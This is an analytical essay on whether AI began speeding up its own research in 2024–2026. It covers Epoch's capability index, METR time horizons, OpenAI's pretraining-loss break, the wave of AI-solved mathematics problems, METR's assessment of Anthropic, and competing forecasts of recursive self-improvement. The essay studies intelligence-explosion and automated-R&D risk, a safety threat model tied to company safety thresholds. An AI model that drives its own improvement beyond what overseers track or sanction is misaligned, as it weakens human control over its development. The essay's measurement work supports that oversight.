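The best reply is that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. If a laboratory has a third as much computing power for research as for training, then for each model it trains, it has enough for only a third of a full-sized experiment, but enough for more than 3,000 experiments at a ten-thousandth of that size. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss using models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4.

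But predicting how one known method will scale is easier than picking out a new method that will help only at large scale, as multi-query attention shows. Whitfill and Wu also point out that a one-time improvement in the ability to extrapolate, however large, would leave the conditions for an explosion unchanged. The AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, learning from experiments that were ever smaller relative to the frontier. Chan and colleagues consider this plausible but find the evidence mixed.

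A ceiling might also be high enough to matter little. Davidson's model already has one, because he assumed that research needs equipment as well as labour. For hardware research, he made what he called a wild guess that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would speed up progress about a hundredfold. Nobody has measured where the ceiling is, but if the one for software were near that, a year's worth of progress would take about four days until the easy ideas ran out. With the ceiling of two in the table, it would take six months.

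Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so his 49% chance of an explosion assumes that they do not hold research back. If they do, the chance is lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible shortages, including data, human labour for tasks that AI cannot do, and computing power to train the new models or to run the AI researchers. Relieving one shortage may leave research limited by another.

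Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. A company that needed a full run for each new generation would get about four generations a year, however quickly its AI researchers worked. More efficient methods would let it reach a given level of capability in a shorter run, and it could keep improving the same model after pretraining instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these approaches could reduce the delay.

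## Breaks in the measured trend, 2024–2026

If AI were starting to speed up its own development, the curves that track AI progress should eventually bend. Several did between 2024 and 2026, but at different times and by very different amounts.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning exercises. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, and repeated the process with one more data point each time.

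On every measure except WeirdML, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast, so these measures show both a jump and an acceleration. Several upward-bending curves forecast almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no tools, conditions developers had not trained them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change. The measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

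The frontier can also accelerate when only one company does. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, in a LessWrong comment from late 2026, separated the ECI by developer. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, which put the company in the lead, so for a while its trend and the frontier's were nearly the same. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's. Each company had sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that both gains came from large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, neither company has yet shown the repeated accelerations that a feedback loop would produce.

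Even Anthropic's single acceleration is open to dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores on the company's internal version of the index. The points fit quite well with a jump when Mythos Preview appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The error bars are also large enough that the whole pattern might be noise.

From September 2024 the ECI frontier rose by about 14 points a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. About a week later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scores about 155 in Epoch AI's table. Eleven months at 14 points a year would have taken the record to about 168, so the new models were about six points, or five months, ahead of the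 trend.

That is too little to establish a second acceleration. Epoch AI's range for a single model can be ten points wide, as it is for GPT-5.4 Pro (155.4 to 165.5). The two record-holders also came out close together, so they help show how high the frontier was in November but not how fast it was rising. dprkay also argues that people write new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, and that developers then train models with those benchmarks in mind. This might make the index's trend straighter than that of the underlying abilities.

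### Time horizons

To find a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success P on a task to the time t that a human expert needs for it:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks and on 80% of half-hour tasks. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third.

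METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It noted that progress might have been faster since 2024, but it had only six data points to support this. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Using the new figures, *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons doubled about every three and a half months among models released since 2024, or grew about tenfold a year.

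The time horizon therefore accelerated at about the same time as the ECI. This is only partly independent confirmation, because both measures cover many of the same models and weight programming heavily.

Even people who work with the data underestimated the faster rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher recalls a forecast from early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher guessed 24 hours to allow for faster progress, but decided about a month later that this was too low.

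Nobody can say with confidence whether horizons reached that length, because METR began to run out of hard enough tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its results, which requires tasks the model often fails. A model that succeeds at nearly every task would get similar results whether its horizon was 20 hours or 80. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because timing a 40-hour task means paying an expert for a week's work, ideally several times.

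Even the shorter human times are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this. METR normally averages only the successful human attempts, and including the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to better experts, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

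Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a horizon could rise quickly within the 2-to-30-minute range without any unusual improvement in the model. But this cannot explain the growth from 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about five hours for Opus 4.5 by December, because both horizons are well above that range. That growth implies a doubling time of roughly three to four months.

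*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tasks that METR published in November 2026, including much longer tasks and some that require judgment. The results, summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), show that ability continued to grow exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, although the best attempts had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

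METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Improvement from a bad design to a nearly acceptable one has no natural equivalent of a doubling time. If research depends heavily on judgment, the clearest trend covers the part of the job AI was already best at.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. The company published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to these figures, and the lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

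overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives several of the values. Perplexity, the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing among, follows from the loss.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

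The first nine months after the break can be converted into years of progress at the earlier rate:

0.156 × 0.75 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 5.3 years

Subtracting the nine months that passed leaves OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its old trend. This is less than half the lead AI Impacts requires for a "moderate" discontinuity. Cotra and Denain's fit also has a change of slope instead of a jump.

The old trend is a poor baseline, though, because it was so flat. OpenAI's models hardly improved on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, which was larger. The new rate is four to ten times the old one, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work. The nine months therefore contain three to seven and a half years of progress at the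 old rate.

Cutting the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Mowshowitz notes that an unreleased OpenAI model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, the company's latest product, so the loss was still falling.

Steady growth in computation cannot explain this steepening, because under a power law the loss would then fall by slightly less each year. Unless the measurements are misleading, OpenAI must have increased computation much faster than before, found better methods or changed its training data.

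The break may be partly an artefact of measurement. Ord has suggested that the graph's shape could be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break, but he mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose the new method split the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token would then be harder to predict, and the loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96 even if the model were just as good. This would hide some of the progress made before 2026. Adding it back would raise the earlier rate to roughly 0.037 a year. The loss would still fall steeply in 2026, but about four times as fast as before instead of seven.

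The test also covers only code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the amount of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that can improve a base model. If OpenAI raised the share of code in 2026, its models would get better at predicting code faster than at predicting everything else.

### Backlog, spare chips or AI assistance

gw's explanation, a backlog of research and spare computing power after two years of stalled pretraining, fits public information about OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw counts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last.

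On this account, the flat and steep periods are connected, and a single line through both is a better guide to the future. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91. If OpenAI reached 0.76 around September 2026, when its internal model solved Navier–Stokes, the average fall was about 0.04 a year. That is twice the rate from before the break and about a quarter of the rate after it. If OpenAI has only caught up with its trend from before the stall, AI Impacts would count no discontinuity, but there are too few loss figures from before the stall to tell.

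AI assistance is the more consequential explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress there was about twice as fast as before, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that growth in the company's training computation had not sped up. Something similar could have happened at OpenAI. But in his post about the loss curve, Pachocki expects the main effect to come later. He thinks pretraining could conceivably have a rapid succession of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, like the one in mathematics, so he probably doesn't think AI had already caused most of the fall in 2026.

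Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. According to METR's reading, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared directly. Researchers at both companies had capable AI helping them in 2026, but only OpenAI had a long stall to recover from, so the much sharper corner in its curve looks mostly like the end of that stall. AI assistance might explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster, since a backlog at OpenAI cannot.

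Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would settle part of the argument. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI simply trained with more computation. If they lie below it, the methods or the data improved, though it would still be unclear whether people or AI had found the improvements. Later models will help too. The loss should start falling more slowly once the backlog runs out if gw's explanation is right, but keep falling as steeply or more so if AI assistance is the main cause.

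### Why the indices stayed straight

METR found no break in February 2026 in either the ECI or its own capability index, though benchmark scores might have been expected to accelerate if base models began improving so much faster that month. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation on 5 December in a short METR note, which had less review than METR's full reports.

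Their idea, as Techkoll describes it, is that a finished model's ability depends on how well its base model predicts text and how well it uses a long output, such as a chain of reasoning, to work towards an answer. Benchmarks usually let a model write as much as it needs, so a model that gets better at using long outputs scores higher even if its pretraining loss stays the same.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about equal losses, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, the 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan saw the same at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities but barely changed the loss.

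Suppose better reasoning adds 13 points to a company's index score in 2025 and better pretraining adds 1. In 2026, reasoning adds 4 points and pretraining adds 10. The index rises by 14 points in both years, but progress measured only by the loss is ten times as fast in 2026. METR thinks the balance between reasoning and pretraining did change over time in OpenAI's models, but presents this as a hypothesis, not a measurement.

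If they are right, a straight line on the ECI is weaker evidence of a steady process than it looks. The line would have stayed straight in early 2026 only because one source of progress sped up while the other slowed down, and the two may not keep offsetting each other. The index would accelerate if both improved quickly in the same year, and it would slow if pretraining levelled off before reinforcement learning picked up again.

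### The wave of solved problems

Mathematics changed much more abruptly than any other measure in this period. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, the user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. By AI Impacts' method, those six months contained more than 34 years of progress at the earlier average rate, which is easily enough for a moderate discontinuity.

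The number of solved problems can jump without a jump in ability. Suppose the difficulty of 100 problems follows a bell curve, with an average of 100 points and a standard deviation of 10. An AI's ability rises by 7 points every half-year, and it solves each problem as soon as its ability reaches the problem's difficulty.

| Half-year | Ability at the end | Newly solved | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
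| 1 | 80 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 87 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 94 | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | 101 | 27 | 54 |

Anyone watching only the count would have seen almost no change for years, then a rapid increase. The same pattern appears with long proofs, but there it happens because a small gain in accuracy per step greatly raises the chance of getting every step right.

The number of problems solved also depends on how many attempts someone pays for. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes would have cost about $15 million at public prices, and before 2026 nobody had good reason to spend that much on an AI attempt at a famous problem. Once a few attempts succeeded, it made sense to try the rest of the list. Computer-checked proofs also let the agents find many of their own mistakes without waiting for a mathematician. More money and easier checking would have made the count rise faster than ability did.

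The other measures fit this explanation better than they fit a general leap in intelligence. The ECI was only about five months ahead of schedule in November 2026, and METR's staff were still unimpressed by the tests that models designed. Anthropic's models also solved famous problems in 2026, although the company's loss curve has no bend as sharp as the one in OpenAI's.

Steady gains are probably not the whole explanation, however. Pachocki links OpenAI's first major mathematical results to a loss of about 0.76. At the rate of improvement before February 2026, OpenAI would have needed several more years to reach that loss. So OpenAI did cross a threshold, but its pretraining progress had sped up sharply just before. The solved problems were also not all of one easy kind. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with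 a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

To forecast the wave, forecasters would have needed to measure how difficult the famous problems were for AI on the same scale as the models' ability. Mathematicians knew only that people had failed to solve them. The same gap makes the next few years hard to interpret. In the example, the number of new solutions peaks when the AI's ability passes the average difficulty, then declines even though ability keeps rising at the same rate. If AI solves fewer famous problems in 2027 than in 2026, progress may have slowed, or the remaining problems may just be harder.

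## Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, 2026

Benchmark trends can show that AI is improving faster, but not why. Finding out whether AI itself was the cause required examining how a leading company does its research. In August 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic let METR do this.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use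 it, which let it put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

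The interval understates the uncertainty because it is based on only one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

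METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, though other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without people, but researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

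Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and might speed up its rivals. METR could name some of the missing items, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not reveal their contents. Its reasons for the 80% guess are also missing.

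In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make. That is possible, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure about it too.

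Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. But Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the assessment. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

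METR's access revealed one difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same report Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

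The factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Anthropic meets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. When Anthropic filed to go public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

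### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

A doubling may sound modest for a technology that writes most of its makers' code. But if AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps:

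1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2–3 times because METR's doubling and AI's share in it are both uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in a model where progress is proportional to the square root of each. To make algorithms improve 2–3 times as fast with no extra experiments, AI must then multiply labour by the square of that, or 4–9 times.
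3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring used to grow quickly enough to offset this at the old pace, but it has not sped up to match the new one. AI therefore has to help more each month just to keep progress at double speed. After several months, Cotra thinks, the necessary multiplier may be about 10.

She uses "a tenfold speed-up" to mean that each researcher gets ten days to think, read and talk, as well as to code, for every day that passes in the outside world. That is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in each other's way.

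The 2.5 to 3 in her first step is what follows if algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier progress. Suppose they supplied half. Progress used to consist of one unit from algorithms and one from computation, two in total. To reach four with computation still supplying one, algorithms must supply three. The same arithmetic works for the rest of METR's range:

| Overall progress speeds up by | Algorithms must improve faster by | Labour multiplier after step 2 |
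|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45–1.6 times | 2–2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6–9 |
| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 |

METR's uncertainty about how much overall progress has accelerated therefore implies a much larger uncertainty about how much AI has sped up researchers' work. If the true acceleration is 1.4, a threefold speed-up in their work would be enough to explain it, or less if AI caused only part of the acceleration.

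The second step also depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, rather than the 1 that Cotra assumes, labour replaces experiments more easily and the range of 4–9 falls to about 3–6. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress, so most of her range would be out of reach. If a shortage of experiments severely limits research, AI labour is unlikely to have doubled Anthropic's overall progress, unless AI has also helped researchers learn more from each experiment. If METR is right about the cause, its finding is evidence against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two models.

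Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound, since better models would speed up researchers further. The simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls it naive. It holds only if returns to research effort stay high enough that each software gain brings the next one sooner.

### Can researchers judge their own speed?

Cotra notes that her multiplier of 10 is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report with the company's internal models. This agreement is less reassuring because people have not been very good at judging how much AI helps them.

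In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them faster. METR (2026) tried to update this result, but it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR believes AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

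A survey by METR (2026) found smaller gains than Anthropic employees reported. The typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for extra tasks that they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Respondents also recalled that AI was making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, about when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so they could both be right, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution. METR's staff gave lower estimates than other respondents.

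METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because it was small, offered only coarse answer choices and framed the questions badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

By spring, Anthropic was reporting a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one strict reading of that figure, in which Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI at all if its technical employees worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. The essay considers a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely, and says that if it were true, advanced AI should be expected much sooner. Cotra's calculation uses the same strict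 sense, so the staff's figure of 12 supports it only if they were also using that sense.

Records of what people produced don't rely on self-assessment, but they can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

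Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argued that the increase in code still implies a large gain in research output. If coding and everything else matter equally to research, so that output is proportional to the square root of each, then eight times as much code with no more of anything else would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. In all of the several standard models Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

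A reader of Kwa's post described how that assumption could fail. Their team could now test more product ideas in code, but found good ones about as often as before. Another reader considered the case where the non-coding half of the job is a strict bottleneck. If writing code took no time, researchers could at most double their output by spending all their time on that half, and they would need only twice as much code. Producing eight times as much code means either that the bottleneck is looser than this or that much of the extra code is worth little.

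*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) discusses figures OpenAI published in November. Researchers' use of AI had risen by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 considers this evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should produce a similar speed-up.

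If computing power were the limit, one would expect the number of experiments to stay flat. But in Cotra's model, labour can speed up research without more experiments, if people choose and design them better. The count also does not measure the experiments' size. OpenAI's figures show that ten times as much AI use does not bring ten times as much research, but they are compatible with a smaller speed-up, perhaps even the one METR found.

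### A speed-up that arrived late

The main rival explanation, which nostalgebraist suggests, is that large-scale reinforcement learning roughly doubled the pace of progress at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic about a year later, without AI having to do any of the research. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not good enough then, so nostalgebraist asks why a similar change at Anthropic a year later should need a different explanation.

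The frontier is the higher of the two companies' lines at any time. Anthropic's line was a little steeper than OpenAI's before either line bent, and was also steeper after both had bent, so Anthropic caught up and took the lead. If AI were already compounding its own progress, one might expect the frontier's pace to have doubled twice, to four times the original rate, but it has not.

A change in which company leads can also make other figures accelerate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would have raised the overall growth rate even if neither company's own growth had sped up.

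nostalgebraist's account might also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Some of them were already on their faster path during METR's baseline period, from March 2024 to October 2025, so the later change in a combined trend would be smaller.

The account's timing is a weakness, because Anthropic released a model that could reason step by step in February 2025, about eight months before the company's trend changed. Reinforcement learning on a large enough scale may have come later, but METR's published assessment gives no separate figures for each stage of training, so the public cannot tell. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the *current* acceleration, though it thinks other factors were important at the start. If both are true and the pace stayed about double, AI's help must have grown roughly as fast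 as the other factors faded. That is possible, but nostalgebraist's single cause is a simpler explanation.

### A one-off jump

Anthropic may instead have gained a lot at once from a bigger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) considers this explanation for Mythos Preview, which, according to leaked information, belongs to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus line. If Anthropic trained it with more computation than the trend would suggest, later models might improve more slowly, though perhaps still faster than the old rate.

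Data from inside Anthropic weaken this reading. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a step at Mythos and little other change. But adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and he thinks they rule out a simple step. METR's finding about training computation is also evidence against a simple step.

dprkay combines a jump at Mythos with a steeper slope afterwards, but the timing doesn't fit this well. If AI caused the steeper slope, the change should have come some time after the model responsible, because researchers need to learn how to use a new model and then train the next one. dprkay allowed ten weeks for this and got a slope 1.69 times the old one. If the pace changed as early as late 2025, the cause would have to be the weaker Opus 4.5, which makes Mythos a poor explanation for the whole acceleration.

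Part of the gain may also come from Anthropic's smaller Opus models catching up with its Mythos models. dprkay estimates that since the break, the Opus models have been rising by almost 35 points a year and the Mythos models by 27–29. Anthropic can train Opus on the output of Mythos, which would help Opus improve quickly until it draws level. If Opus kept improving faster, it would soon overtake Mythos, so either Opus will slow down or Mythos will speed up.

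dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. A gradual rise like that would fit METR's account better than a single change in October 2025 does. But dprkay also lists ordinary reasons for faster progress. Two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that Anthropic blacked out, leaving only the information that it was not AI.

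### Naam's doubts

The writer Ramez Naam questions both the size of the acceleration and where it could lead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* mentions that Naam used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's scale to the public one. The conversion matters because Anthropic may work harder on the tests in its own index, which would exaggerate its progress on that index.

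His case against runaway self-improvement goes back to 2014, when he argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's capability. If a mind that is twice as capable is four times as hard to design, an AI that has doubled its ability needs twice as long for its next doubling. AI would then speed up research for a while without causing an intelligence explosion. His argument implies that the returns to research effort are below 1, and measurements of those returns are too rough to prove him wrong. A doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't either, since his argument is consistent with a burst of progress when AI first becomes useful.

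### What each explanation predicts

These explanations fit the past year about equally well but lead to different forecasts. METR's trend line for Anthropic since October 2025 rises by about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. For each explanation, the table assumes a simple pace for the following year. Its exact numbers are illustrative, because none of these writers committed to them.

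| Explanation | Assumed pace over the next year | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | Returns at once to 15 points a year | 8 | 15 |
| AI helps, but ideas get harder faster (Naam) | Falls gradually from 29 to 15 | 13 | 22 |
| Reasoning speed-up arrived late (nostalgebraist) | Stays at 29 | 15 | 29 |
| AI's help compounds (Cotra) | Rises gradually from 29 to 58 | 18 | 44 |

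After six months, the last three rows are only five points apart, and a single model's score can be off by several points. The rows would be much easier to tell apart after a year. nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts that a developer that has not yet scaled up this kind of training will have one similar speed-up when it does. The explanation also allows for a slowdown. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training computation that the share may never double again. If progress came mainly from raising that share, the line would flatten.

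Anthropic gave the first new figure on 4 December, when it mentioned an internal model with an AECI of 186.3. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compared this with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. A commenter there pointed out that a new Opus would have reached 185 by mid-November if progress had continued at the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, so the internal model was on trend. Another commenter said that Anthropic's best internal score had risen 4.5 points since September, in about two months.

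A gain of 4.5 points in two months is 27 points a year, close to the straight line. The old pace would have added about 2.5 points in that time, so the result is weak evidence against a jump followed by a return to the old pace. It is almost no evidence about whether AI's help is compounding, because two months is too short for the pace to have changed much. The 4.5-point figure may also be slightly wrong, since Anthropic gave Fable 5.2's sister model, Mythos 5.2, a score of only 177.1 in another document and may have changed how it weights the tests.

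### How forecasters moved

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's doubling and its 80% guess to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. They calculate that this pace is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast to many readers.

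Less than three months earlier, the group had published probabilities for the pace of progress in November 2026. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large. In August he had also given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

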